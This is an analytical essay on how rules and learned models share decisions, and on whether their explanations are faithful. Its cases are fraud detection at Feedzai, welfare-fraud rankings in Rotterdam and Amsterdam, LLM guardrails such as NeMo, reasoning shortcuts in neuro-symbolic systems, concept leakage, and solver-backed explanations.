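Analysts think more in terms such as "suspicious payment" than in raw inputs, so researchers have tried to build these concepts into the model. Someone has to label past payments with the concepts, which is expensive. In *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability*, Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021) got most of their labels from old fraud rules instead. They worked at Feedzai, a fraud detection company, and had records of about six million payments and the rules each one triggered.

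They first matched each rule to one or more of 14 concepts, and experts checked the matches. For example, a rule about a user who had tried several different cards in the past week pointed to "Suspicious Customer" and "Suspicious Payment". Every past payment that had triggered this rule then got both labels. The team trained a neural network to predict the concepts from the payment data and to predict fraud from the concepts, by minimising

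α × (error in predicting fraud) + (1 − α) × (error in predicting concepts)

A higher α gives more weight to fraud detection relative to the explanations. A second stage adjusted the network with a small set of human-labelled payments.

The best network trained on 842 payments labelled by people caught only about 15 per cent of frauds when it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest payments. The better networks trained on 4.8 million payments labelled by the rules caught more than half. But they scored only between 20 and 30 per cent on a measure of how well their predicted concepts matched the experts' labels, while the best networks trained only on human labels had exceeded 50 per cent. Belém and colleagues suggest that noise in the rule labels was one cause, since these overlapped little with the experts' labels. The second stage recovered most of the loss, and the best final network was better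 than the original ones at both catching fraud and predicting concepts.

The resulting explanation describes the network in terms taken from the old rules. The fraud prediction uses only the 14 concept scores, so those scores do produce it. In the customer-retention model from Krukrubo and colleagues, by contrast, the predicted explanation code had no influence on the forecast. The old rules never run on a new payment, so the network might give a high "Suspicious Payment" score to someone who has used one card all year, because other facts about the payment resemble those of people who tried many cards.

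After the first stage alone, a concept score mostly predicts which old rules would have fired. Human labels then bring it closer to what an expert means by the concept's name. Because the model is also being trained to detect fraud, the score can pick up useful information unrelated to that name. An auditor would therefore need to compare the scores with experts' labels to see whether the names fit, and to change one score and rerun the last layer to see whether it affected the decision.

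*DiConStruct* (2024), a later concept method, also checked its explanations using 2,643 payments labelled by fraud analysts. It trains a surrogate that explains an existing black-box model through concepts, so its concept scores don't produce the original model's decisions.

### Six rules beside a neural network

Another design runs rules and a network together on every payment. Emmimal Alexander built a fraud model of this kind with six differentiable rules, whose outputs change gradually so that training can adjust them. Alexander describes it in full in *Explainable AI in Production*, published on Towards Data Science, and argues in *SHAP Is Not Production-Ready* that explanations should come from the model itself, not from a separate tool such as SHAP. The combined model took 0.9 milliseconds to produce a prediction and an explanation, while a version of SHAP that uses random sampling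 took about 30 milliseconds and gave different results when run twice.

Speed and consistency are useful in a payment system, but they don't make an explanation faithful. A program that gave "unusual amount" as the reason for every block would be even faster and perfectly consistent. The explanation is faithful only to the extent that the rules affect the score.

Neither Alexander's summary nor Developments Today's *Explainability that arrives with the prediction* gives the share of the output that comes from the rules. The results they report provide little evidence that the rules improve detection. The model with the rules caught 84.7 per cent of frauds, the same share as the baseline without them, and its AUC was slightly lower. The rules could still have had an effect, since the two models might have caught different frauds.

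Even a published share could mislead. Suppose a model of this kind calculated its score as

score = 0.7 × (network output) + 0.3 × (rule output)

Even with a 30 per cent weight in the score, the rules could move it by only 0.03 if their output stayed between 0.45 and 0.55 for nearly every payment, while the network could move it by up to 0.7. Differences between payments' scores would then come almost entirely from the network. A better test of the rules' influence than their weight would be to hold their output at its average, rerun the model, and count how many payments switched between blocked and approved. Doing the same with the network's output would show how many decisions depended on the network.

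Another problem is that Alexander used a public set of card transactions from the website Kaggle, in which most inputs are anonymous numbers derived from the original facts. A rule built on one of these could affect the score without identifying anything about the payment that a customer or an analyst could check.

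## Welfare fraud: written law sets the penalty, a learned ranking picks who is checked

Welfare agencies usually use a risk score to choose whose file to open, whereas in payment fraud a score can block a payment by itself. Written law governs what happens after that. Dutch law requires people on benefits to report changes in their finances or living situation. If an inspector finds that someone hasn't, the city can reclaim money, impose a fine or end the benefit, and it can cite the duty the person broke.

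The law justifies the penalty, but it doesn't explain why the city examined this person and not a neighbour with the same undeclared income. Selecting a case and judging it are separate decisions, and the city can impose a penalty only if it opens a person's file and finds a breach. By the test applied to the lender's refusals, the ranking and the breach are both decisive, but in the letter announcing the penalty, the city has to justify only its finding of a breach.

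### Equal behaviour, unequal checking

Suppose a city pays benefits to two groups of 1,000 people, and 10 per cent of each group break a reporting rule. A learned ranking selects 100 people in group A and 300 in group B for inspection. Within each group, it selects rule-breakers no better than chance, and the inspectors catch every breach among the people they check.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
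| Rule-breakers | 100 | 100 |
| People checked | 100 | 300 |
| Penalties | 10 | 30 |
| Rule-breakers never checked | 90 | 70 |
| People checked who broke no rule | 90 | 270 |

All 40 penalties are lawful, and a judge who reviewed them one at a time on appeal would uphold each one. But group B commits half of the breaches and gets three-quarters of the penalties, and the city investigates three times as many of its innocent members. The judge would miss this unequal treatment because most of the evidence is in the files that the city didn't open.

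An official who compared 30 penalties with 10 might also conclude that group B cheats more. Dividing penalties by checks corrects the mistake here, because inspectors found a breach in 10 per cent of the files from each group. That correction fails if the city picks people differently in each group. If it chose people in A at random but followed up tips in B, and 30 per cent of the tips were right, B's rate per check would be three times A's even though both groups cheat equally often. A model trained on those checks would rank B higher.

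### How Rotterdam's ranking worked

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked them with a model first built by the consulting firm Accenture. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model, its code and its training data. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how the system worked and how they tested it.

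The model was a gradient boosting machine, the same type of model that produces the boosted-tree scores used in lending. It combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, and used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood and language skills. It gave each person a score between 0 and 1, and the city referred roughly the 1,000 highest scorers for investigation each year. Some had to show bank statements, and others got home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), a copy of one of the WIRED articles, reports that the model supplied up to a third of the people the city investigated each year. The city found the rest by other methods, such as checks on single men in a particular neighbourhood.

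The model was trained on 12,707 past investigations to predict whether a case was "unlawful". Gemeente Rotterdam's project report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), defines a case as unlawful if the investigation led the city to reclaim money or to change or end the benefit. The project team left out intent because they couldn't always establish it from the records, so the score did not distinguish between someone who hid a job and someone who misunderstood a form.

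In a 2017 pilot, the city investigated 151 people with high scores and 101 chosen at random. It ended benefits or reclaimed money in 40.4 per cent of the first group and 30.7 per cent of the second, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). It ended benefits for 22.5 per cent of the first group and 8.9 per cent of the second, which was a statistically significant difference. But high scorers had also more often left welfare for work or study before anyone could investigate them, so the model may partly have been predicting who was about to leave. Everyone in the high-scoring group had been investigated before, compared with 31 per cent of the random group.

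### Who scored high

Braun and colleagues used a form of matched-pair testing in which they made two copies of the training records, changed one fact for everyone in each copy, and compared the scores. The model flagged people about 2.2 times as often when their records listed poor Dutch rather than good Dutch, and 1.25 times as often when their records listed them as women rather than men. Age had the largest effect of any input, and younger people scored higher. When the researchers changed several facts together, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

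The copies also helped to separate the effect of one fact from the effects of others that tend to accompany it. Parents were about twice as likely as other people to be flagged, but when only parenthood changed, parents of one child were over-represented among the high scorers by 9 per cent. Most of the gap came from other facts, such as having been in a relationship.

These tests show how the model ranked people, but not whether the groups it ranked highly broke the rules more often. The city withheld the outcomes that would have settled this. The effect of age is especially hard to trust because the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880.

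Even with the whole model available, an individual score was hard to explain. Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old whom the model had selected, entered her details into a reconstruction of it. The score started at 0.35, the value for an average person, and ended at 0.64. Changing the gender from male to female raised it from a little over 0.4 to 0.51, although the average effect of gender across the training data was only about 0.02. The decision trees apply different tests to men and women, so the effect of gender depends on the rest of the record and on the order in which details are entered, as with interacting factors in a credit score.

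### What claimants and officials could see

People who got a letter about an investigation had no such reconstruction. In 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined the system, and its report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") concluded that recipients could not properly see what part the algorithm had played in their invitation. One man, whom the WIRED article calls Oran, spent three years fighting an accusation of fraud and won back €6,000 without learning why the city had picked him. He requested his scores and got them five months later. The scores were in the top 15 per cent, partly because of his postcode and a history of depression. They could plausibly have explained the investigation, but the files showed that he had actually been selected in a check on single men.

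Caseworkers supplied some of the inputs, but their manual didn't mention that their notes fed the score. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a copy of a second WIRED article, counts 54 inputs based on caseworkers' judgements of people, including their appearance. The system recorded one comment field as 1 if it contained anything and 0 if it was blank, so praise and criticism had the same effect. Senior officials weren't much better informed. Half of the people in the data had their language coded as 0, and the city could not explain what that meant. In 2021 a city councillor, Richard Moti, said there was "no bias in both the input and output".

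Annemarie de Rotte, who runs the city's income department, defended the system by saying that human consultants always assessed the people it flagged and decided whether to remove their benefits. This is a fair defence of the penalties. In the 2017 pilot, the city mixed the two groups and didn't tell investigators who belonged to which, so a high score couldn't prejudice them.

It is a poor defence of the selection, though, because an investigator who doesn't know why a file was selected can't notice that the reason was bad. Officials in the pilot did screen the lists first and removed 242 of 700 people, mainly people who no longer received benefits, whose payments the city had suspended, or who had recently been investigated. Officials could apply these criteria without checking whether the score made sense.

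The defence also implies that an investigation is harmless unless it ends in a penalty. Ceelie's investigation took more than five months and found no wrongdoing, and she had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. No later decision about her benefits could undo that. If a court applied the SCHUFA test of whether a score plays a determining role, the city could deny such a role much more easily for the penalty than for the choice of whom to investigate.

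Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. The audit office had warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and produce biased results, and that nobody was clearly responsible for the system's fairness. The city told Braun and colleagues that its own tests had found similar biases, and that it had changed the inputs four times but could not remove them.

### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. Its Smart Check system screened new welfare applications to decide which to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model, an explainable boosting machine. This type of model adds up the separate effects of its inputs, sometimes with joint effects for a few pairs, so people can plot how each input changes the score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous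 benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. A threshold rule sent any application scoring above 0.56 for investigation.

The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts recheck those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city wanted mistaken investigations to fall equally across groups, so it compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The share was 17.7 per cent for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7 per cent for Dutch applicants.

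By another measure, the model did worse on Dutch people. It was wrong about 40 per cent of the Dutch people it flagged and 33 per cent of the non-Dutch. When two groups differ in the share of applications that deserve investigation, a model generally can't equalise all such measures at once. The city chose the measure based on how many innocent people were investigated, which suits a system whose immediate effect is to investigate people.

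To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had deserved investigation counted less if the person had a non-Western nationality and more if they had a Western one. The reverse applied to cases that hadn't deserved investigation. The city then used the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023.

| | More often wrongly flagged: nationality | More often wrongly flagged: gender |
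|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | women |
| First model | non-Dutch, by 30% | men, by 14% |
| Adjusted model, past applications | about equal | men |
| Adjusted model, live pilot | Dutch | women, by 22% |

The adjustment worked on past applications, although it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. In the pilot, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. It probably flagged more people because over half of its training cases had been labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A higher threshold could have fixed that. Lighthouse Reports found no equally simple explanation for the reversed bias, some of which may have been chance, given the pilot's size.

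In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The project manager had wanted another year of testing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review. Groot Wassink said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from Deloitte.

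### What readability solved

Because the model was readable, people could argue about specific parts of it. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates reviewed the proposed inputs, and the city removed several, including age, in response. The council still opposed the project, partly because it estimated that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city also promised that the system would show which data had led to a flag. One employee would check whether the application really needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit. This arrangement answers the objection to Rotterdam's defence better than Rotterdam did, because the first employee was supposed to review the selection itself.

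But nobody could have found the bias by reading the model, which didn't use nationality or gender as inputs. A plot can show that having several past addresses raises the score, but it doesn't show which groups move house most often, or whether the caseworkers who labelled the training cases judged them correctly. The city found the bias by comparing flags with investigation results for each group, which it could also have done with a black box.

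A readable ranking can still be a bad one. Several Dutch cities had used a fraud scorecard that gave people points for factors such as education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that some municipalities kept using the same calculation after it was withdrawn nationally in 2020. "We investigated you because you are a parent in this neighbourhood" might accurately explain such a score, and most people would see at once what was wrong with choosing whom to investigate that way.

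Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although its tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The caseworkers' hunches aren't written down as a formula either. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. At that time, campaigners in France were taking the national welfare authority to court over an algorithm that they say discriminates against disabled people and those on low incomes.

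### Explaining the selection

*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) sets out an independent committee's advice on the Rotterdam case. Formally, re-examining a benefit isn't a fraud inquiry, which requires concrete evidence and follows a separate procedure. The city can therefore open someone's file without suspecting them, though people invited to a re-examination often feel accused. The committee nevertheless held that Dutch administrative law and the GDPR require cities to be able to explain the selection as well as the outcome, and that a model like Rotterdam's was too complex for this.

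It would allow profiling under strict conditions, with inputs clearly connected to the purpose, such as missed appointments or reminders to send information. It rejected others, including postcode, gender, visits to a psychologist and caseworkers' impressions of assertiveness. It also recommended combining profiling with random samples, which would show how common breaches are among people the profile does not select.

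By March 2023 Rotterdam was randomly choosing which people to investigate. Judging by the pilot's figures, this finds somewhat fewer breaches per investigation. But the city can fully explain why it opened a file by saying that the person's name came up in a random draw, and an auditor can check this against the record of the draw.

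## Guardrails on language models: exact rules applied to labels that a model assigns

In Rotterdam, a learned ranking determined whose file was opened, and after an investigation, written law determined the penalty. A chatbot can go through similar steps between a user's question and its reply. A model labels the message, and a written rule, such as one against giving medical advice, is applied to the label. Developers call these checks guardrails. They run before or after a language model and can block or change its input or output.

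### One request through the pipeline

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early guardrail toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA. The toolkit sits between the user and the language model, and developers write their rules in Colang, a small language that mixes English and Python. A simple rule can take two lines, one naming a kind of user message and the other what the bot does next.

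Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot has a rule against giving medical advice, and a customer writes, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" With all the checks switched on, the message goes through five steps:

1. An input check asks a language model whether the message would make a chatbot break its moderation policies. If the model answers yes, a rule stops the message.
2. The toolkit finds the developers' stored example messages that most resemble this one and puts them in a prompt with their labels. A language model then writes a label for the new message, in this case "ask for medical advice".
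3. The program that applies the rules finds the one for that label and reads off the next step, "say that the bot cannot give medical advice".
4. A language model writes a reply that carries out this step.
5. An output check asks a language model whether the reply is legal, ethical and harmless. If the model answers no, a rule replaces the reply with a standard message.

Only the third step is exact throughout. The first and last steps also apply exact rules, but each applies them to a single word that a model produces.

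If the model had labelled the same question "ask about a product" in the second step, the customer would have got an answer. Deleting the rule would also have changed the outcome, so the outcome depended on both the rule and the label. But the rule is the same for every customer, so only the difference in labels can explain why this question got a refusal and a question about pack sizes didn't.

Readable rules make some mistakes easy to find. In the code that Rebedea and colleagues give for the output check, any answer containing the letters "no" counts as a no. If the checking model replied "Yes, it is not harmful", the system would block a harmless message. A programmer can spot this by reading the code, but can't tell from it which questions the model will label as medical.

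The language model may have generated some of the rules in a log. If none of the developers' rules matches a label, the toolkit prompts the model to propose the next step, using similar rules as examples. If a travel company wrote a procedure for booking bus tickets, for instance, the model might produce a similar one for flights. An auditor would need to know which steps people wrote and which the model generated during the conversation.

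### How often the labels are right

Rebedea and colleagues tested the labelling on messages to a bank, using three test messages for each of 77 categories. The table gives the percentage of messages that each language model labelled correctly when the toolkit could search all the stored examples.

| Language model | Label, exact wording | Label, similar wording accepted | Next step, exact wording |
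|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 77 | 82 | 83 |
| llama2-13b-chat | 76 | – | 78 |
| falcon-7b-instruct | 70 | 76 | 75 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 38 | 73 | 45 |
| dolly-v2-3b | 32 | 62 | 40 |

The values in the second column are higher because the models generate labels freely instead of choosing from a list. GPT-3.5 Turbo often worded a category differently, so an exact match failed. The toolkit can accept a label that is close enough in meaning, but then a similarity score and a cutoff help decide whether a rule applies.

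The stored examples also affect the labels. With only one example per category, text-davinci-003 labelled 50 per cent of the messages correctly, down from 77 per cent. A developer can therefore change who gets refused by adding or removing examples, without changing the written rules.

These models are very old, and current ones would probably do much better. But even a good classifier can produce many false explanations if the category is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 messages ask for medical advice, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It flags 190 real requests and 196 others. The rule is then applied correctly to all 386 flagged messages and refuses them, but the explanation "we declined because you asked for medical advice" is false for just over half of the people who read it.

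A different difficulty with the moderation checks is telling whether the guardrail changed the outcome. Rebedea and colleagues tried 100 harmful and 100 helpful requests. With both checks on, GPT-3.5 Turbo left about 99 of the harmful requests unanswered and blocked 2 of the helpful ones. With no guardrail, it declined 93 of the harmful ones, so at least 92 would have gone unanswered either way, like the bankrupt applicants whose scores were also too low. The checks mattered far more for text-davinci-003, which declined 24 harmful requests without them and 97 with them.

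Other checks also treat a model's judgement as fact. One asks a language model whether a reply follows from a source document, and the model was right about 80 per cent of the time. Another asks the chatbot the same question several times and adds a warning if the answers disagree, because invented facts tend to vary. This second check measures only agreement, so a chatbot that makes the same mistake every time passes it.

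The review *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) discusses a guardrail in which a language model sorts text into categories. It concludes that such a system is not guaranteed to be reliable, because the result depends on how well the model understands the categories. It adds that NeMo's effectiveness is closely tied to the search for similar examples.

Newer labelling models reveal even less about why they chose a label. NeMo's steps made a reply about three times as slow and expensive as an unguarded one, and companies now offer models built for quick classification. *Decision models like Jev don’t explain their answers* (Rao, 2026) describes several, including Jev from TypeSafe AI and a service from OpenAI. They return a label and a confidence value in a fixed format, without written reasoning. Developers like the format because ordinary software can read it without interpreting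 any text. But a fixed format doesn't make a label correct, and a confidence of 0.97 doesn't show what in the message led to the label. Developers could at least ask an ordinary language model for its reasons, though the ones it gave might not be the real ones.

"Decision model" also has an older, nearly opposite meaning. QCon AI's *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, a conference talk, uses it for business rules that people write and test separately from the rest of the software, and proposes running them as guardrails inside NeMo. A company using either kind could truthfully say that "a decision model" controls its chatbot, but only the older kind gives an auditor rules to read, and those rules may still take a learned label as input.

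### Right answers from wrong labels

In the banking test, the models got the next step right more often than the label. Part of that gap came from labels that were correct but worded differently. Still, a system can take the right action based on a wrong label, and research on networks combined with rules shows that this can happen systematically.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that label what is in an image and pass the labels to fixed rules. It defines a reasoning shortcut as a solution that fits the training data as well as any other but mislabels what is in the image. The driving system that labelled pedestrians as red lights had learned a reasoning shortcut.

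Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. A network labels pictures of handwritten digits, and a rule adds the labels. The training data contain two sums. A picture of a 4 and a picture of a 5 make 9, and a 3 and a 2 make 5. Nobody tells the network which digit is in which picture. It could learn either of these labellings:

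| Picture shows | Intended label | Shortcut label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |

Under the shortcut, the first sum becomes 5 + 4 = 9 and the second becomes 1 + 4 = 5. The rule adds correctly and both answers are right, but every label is wrong. A trace of the second sum would accurately record that the system added 1 and 4, but a reader would take it to mean that the pictures showed a 1 and a 4.

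If the network can use any label from 0 to 9, ten pairs of labels add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 labellings fit the training data. Only one is the intended one. The mistake appears when someone combines the pictures differently. The shortcut labels both a 2 and a 5 as 4, so it gives their sum as 8 instead of 7.

Two more training sums remove every shortcut in this example. In the first, two pictures of a 5 make 10, so the label for that picture has to be 5. The label for the 4 then follows from the original first sum. In the second, a 5 and a 3 make 8, which determines the label for the 3. The label for the 2 then follows from the original second sum.

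More data doesn't always help, because wrong labels can satisfy some rules however many examples there are. If a rule checks only whether two bits differ, a network can label every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still always give the right answer. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system to add digits, using data that included every possible pair. They continued until each kind had produced 30 models that fitted the data almost perfectly. Between 83 and 100 per cent of these models had learned shortcuts. None of the models learned shortcuts when the researchers made the network process each digit separately.

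That remedy failed when the training data were incomplete. In another test, the network saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones. This allowed it to exchange the meanings of even and odd digits and still get every sum right. The researchers compared three systems:

- DeepProbLog applies the rules whenever it gives an answer.
- Logic Tensor Networks also use them when answering, but treat truth as a matter of degree.
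- Semantic Loss uses the rules only as a penalty in training.

They scored labels and answers by F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 100 and falls if a system misses cases or reports false ones. Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 on the sums and 0.3 on the digits. The next table gives the digit scores for all three systems with different additions to their training.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
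|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Correct labels for some digits | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Pressure to use all labels equally | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Both | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |

No single addition was enough, and even the combination worked well for only two of the systems. Another remedy is to train the network on two tasks that use the same labels. In a test with a few digits, DeepProbLog scored 0 for its digit labels after learning only to add and 37.6 after learning only to multiply. It scored 99.8 after learning both, because incorrect labels that give the right sums usually give the wrong products. However, developers have to find a second task and collect data for it.

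The problem extends beyond arithmetic to real driving scenes, where DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for choosing the right actions but only 39.4 for the 21 facts about the road that were supposed to justify them. Training on human labels for those facts raised the fact score to 60.5, while the action score fell to 68.2. Some of the human labels were poor, particularly for scenes where the car could turn left.

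Guardrail classifiers have an advantage over these networks because developers usually train them on labelled messages. The risk returns if a team tunes the classifier by checking only whether the chatbot refused when it should have. For example, if separate rules refuse medical and legal questions, the chatbot will still refuse both when the classifier confuses the two categories. But if the company later deletes the legal rule, the chatbot will start answering medical questions that the classifier labels as legal.

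A company that cares only about refusing the right messages loses nothing as long as its bot does so. Marconato and colleagues write in their 2025 overview that shortcuts are no problem where accurate and rule-abiding outputs are the only goal. They become a problem when someone reuses the labels or offers them as an explanation. For example, a bot may be right to refuse a customer's question about tablets but wrongly explain that it can't give legal advice.

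Researchers can now look for possible shortcuts before training. The overview describes a program that counts them from the rules and the available data. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules, meaning that swapping two labels breaks no rule. A guardrail team could apply the same idea by hand, listing every pair of labels that all its rules treat alike. For those pairs, correct refusals are not evidence that the labels are right, so the team would have to compare the model's labels with labels from people.

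### Labels that carry more than their name

A label can be roughly right and still pass on information that its name doesn't cover. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) examined models that score an input for a few named concepts and then make their prediction from those scores. Feedzai's fraud network has this design, which looks easy to explain because the prediction uses only the scores for named concepts.

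Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to score handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then froze that network and trained a second one to work out from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so neither concept was ever true. The second network should have done no better than chance, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

The second network could do this because the scores varied with how far each digit lay from the boundary that the first network had drawn around 4s or 5s, and that distance reflected the digit's general shape. The second network learned to infer the shape from the scores. Someone who took the concept names literally would conclude that being a 4 helps to predict whether these digits are odd, although none of them was a 4.

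Another experiment measured how much information can leak through a model's scores. The task was to say whether at least two of three independent facts were true, and the model had named scores for only two of them. Those two facts settle the answer when they agree, but half the time they disagree and the answer depends on the third. The best possible AUC from two yes-or-no labels is therefore 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model reached 0.999 because the exact values of the two scores also carried information about the third fact.

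Mahinpei and colleagues tried three remedies. They trained the concept network before the task, as in the digit experiment. They gave the model an unnamed score to hold whatever the named ones left out. They also used a method that removes correlations between the scores. Information leaked in every case. Replacing scores with yes-or-no labels reduces how much can leak, but a modest number of meaningless labels could still capture a surprising amount about the digits.

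*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) still calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of learning concepts from labelled examples. One later remedy adds a side channel that lets the prediction draw on the original image as well as the concepts. This makes the model less likely to encode extra information in the concept scores, but the concepts no longer fully account for the prediction. Concept Energy Models instead learn how well inputs, concepts and predictions fit together, and they reduce leakage while improving accuracy.

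A written rule such as "If the label is medical advice, refuse" limits leakage because it uses only the yes-or-no label. The difference between a score of 0.02 and one of 0.001 can't affect it. Leakage becomes a concern when developers pass confidence scores to another learned component, such as a model that decides which chatbot should reply. An explanation that lists only the labels would then omit part of what the second model used. Even with a yes-or-no label, the classifier may have relied on something irrelevant, such as the writer's spelling, and the rule can't correct that.

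### Proofs about translated text

Some systems translate text into logic instead of just matching a label to a rule. They then use a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements. The solver can produce a proof, which sounds much stronger than a classifier's label.

An employer's policy might allow unpaid leave for staff who have at least 12 months' service and give 30 days' notice. An employee tells the company's chatbot, "I started last March and I'd like to go at the end of next month." A language model translates this into 14 months of service and 35 days of notice, and a solver proves that the policy allows the leave.

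The proof guarantees only that the answer follows from those two numbers and the formal policy. It doesn't show that the employee has 14 months' service, which would be false if the policy restarts the count after a career break. It also doesn't show that a chat message counts as notice, or that whoever turned the staff handbook into logic included its exceptions. Small translation errors also add up. If a policy has four conditions and the model translates each correctly 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, all four are right in about 89 per cent of cases. In the other 11 per cent, the proof is equally valid but relies on at least one false premise.

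Vasileiou and Yeoh's TRACE-CS system answers questions about schedules, such as why one arrangement was chosen over another. A language model turns the question into logical clauses, a solver produces the explanation, and the language model rewrites it in ordinary sentences. They describe the combination as offering correctness guarantees, but the solver can guarantee only the middle step. If a nurse asks why she can't have Friday night off and the model encodes the whole of Friday, the solver will correctly explain why she can't have the whole day off, which isn't what she asked.

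In their overview, Marconato and colleagues identify the same weakness in formal checks of neural networks. An engineer may want to prove that a vehicle always stops for pedestrians. The proof has to use the network's own "pedestrian" label, so it offers little assurance if something other than pedestrians triggers that label.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (October 2026) describes a medical system designed to limit how much the language model interprets. The model reads a patient's records and fills in the conditions used in a clinical guideline, and fixed code then follows the guideline to a decision. When a condition requires a calculation, the model extracts only the raw evidence and the code does the calculation. If a guideline depended on body mass index, for example, the model would extract the patient's height and weight, which a doctor could quickly check against the record.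 If the model were asked only whether the patient was obese, its answer would give the doctor less evidence to check.

The same extracted values always lead to the same path through the guideline, so the trace fully explains how the system got from those values to its decision. It doesn't show that the values are right. Language models also helped write the guideline code, which the researchers then tested, reviewed by hand and froze before the evaluation. When a guideline permits several treatments, a model chooses among them. The rules then explain why the system excluded the treatments that the guideline doesn't permit, but not the final choice.

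### Rules that read plain facts

Rules can better explain a decision when their inputs need no interpretation. An AI agent is a language model that can act, for instance by sending payments or editing files. Its owner might forbid any payment above $500 without a manager's approval. The payment instruction contains the amount, and the payment system will transfer exactly that sum, so a program can compare it with the limit without using a model. If the agent tries to pay $600, the rule explains the block as fully as the bankruptcy rule explained the lender's first 100 refusals.

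This explains only why the payment failed. We would have to examine the model to explain why the agent tried to pay $600, or how it chooses among the payments that the rule allows, some of which may be foolish.

Whether an input is a plain fact also depends on who supplies it. An instruction might include the fields "purpose: refund" and "approved: yes". If the agent fills in the purpose, a rule that exempts refunds relies on a learned label, even though it reads an ordinary data field. The approval is a plain fact only if it comes from the system where the manager gave it. A rule against "risky purchases" would need a model's judgement from the start.

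Developers can record this difference field by field. Microsoft (2026) describes software that turns log entries into a structured document, with a registry that marks which fields need a language model. Code copies the other fields from the source, and an automatic test confirms, for example, that every record has the same severity in the output as in the input. The model answers only specific questions, such as which section an entry belongs in. Each answer includes the entry's identifier, and code merges the answers into the document.

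An auditor can therefore tell what the software copied from what a model judged. A guardrail log that records only "rule 14 applied" doesn't allow this. The identifier shows which entry the model was judging, but not why the model put it in one section rather than another.

### Rules that decide and a model that words the result

The rules can also make the decision themselves, leaving a language model only to put it into words. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to combine rules and language models, gives the example of a clerk who asks, "Can we pay this invoice?" The model passes the question to a set of rules, which return a verdict, the quotations it is based on and a list of any missing evidence. The model turns these into a reply, and the surrounding program then checks that the reply uses the same decision word as the rules.

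That check keeps a refusal from reaching the clerk as an approval, but it wouldn't catch a reply that gave the right verdict with an invented reason. Fixed templates remove the risk altogether, and *Hybrid AI Patterns* recommends them over a model when the audience and wording are known in advance.

*Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) describes stricter checks. Detectors decide whether an incident came from the monitored process, a measuring instrument or the path that carries the data, and a language model explains the finding to an operator. The explanation has to pass six rules. One requires it to name the cause the detectors chose, and another requires every number to match one in the incident's facts, allowing for rounding. If the explanation fails any rule, or the model doesn't respond, the operator sees a template with the cause, its meaning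 and the main evidence.

The template passes all six rules, so everything the operator sees must pass them too, no matter what the model outputs. This guarantee covers only what the rules check. A check on numbers alone would accept a sentence that attributed a correct temperature to the wrong sensor, and no check on the wording can show that the detectors found the true cause.

*Designing Trust-Aware Hybrid AI Systems with Deterministic Reasoning and LLM Explanations*, an article for software engineers, describes how one team adopted this design. The team repeatedly ran identical inputs through its system. The decisions stayed the same, but the explanations varied, and in one run the model gave a reason that appeared nowhere in the inputs. Stricter prompts and less random output reduced the variation but did not end it.

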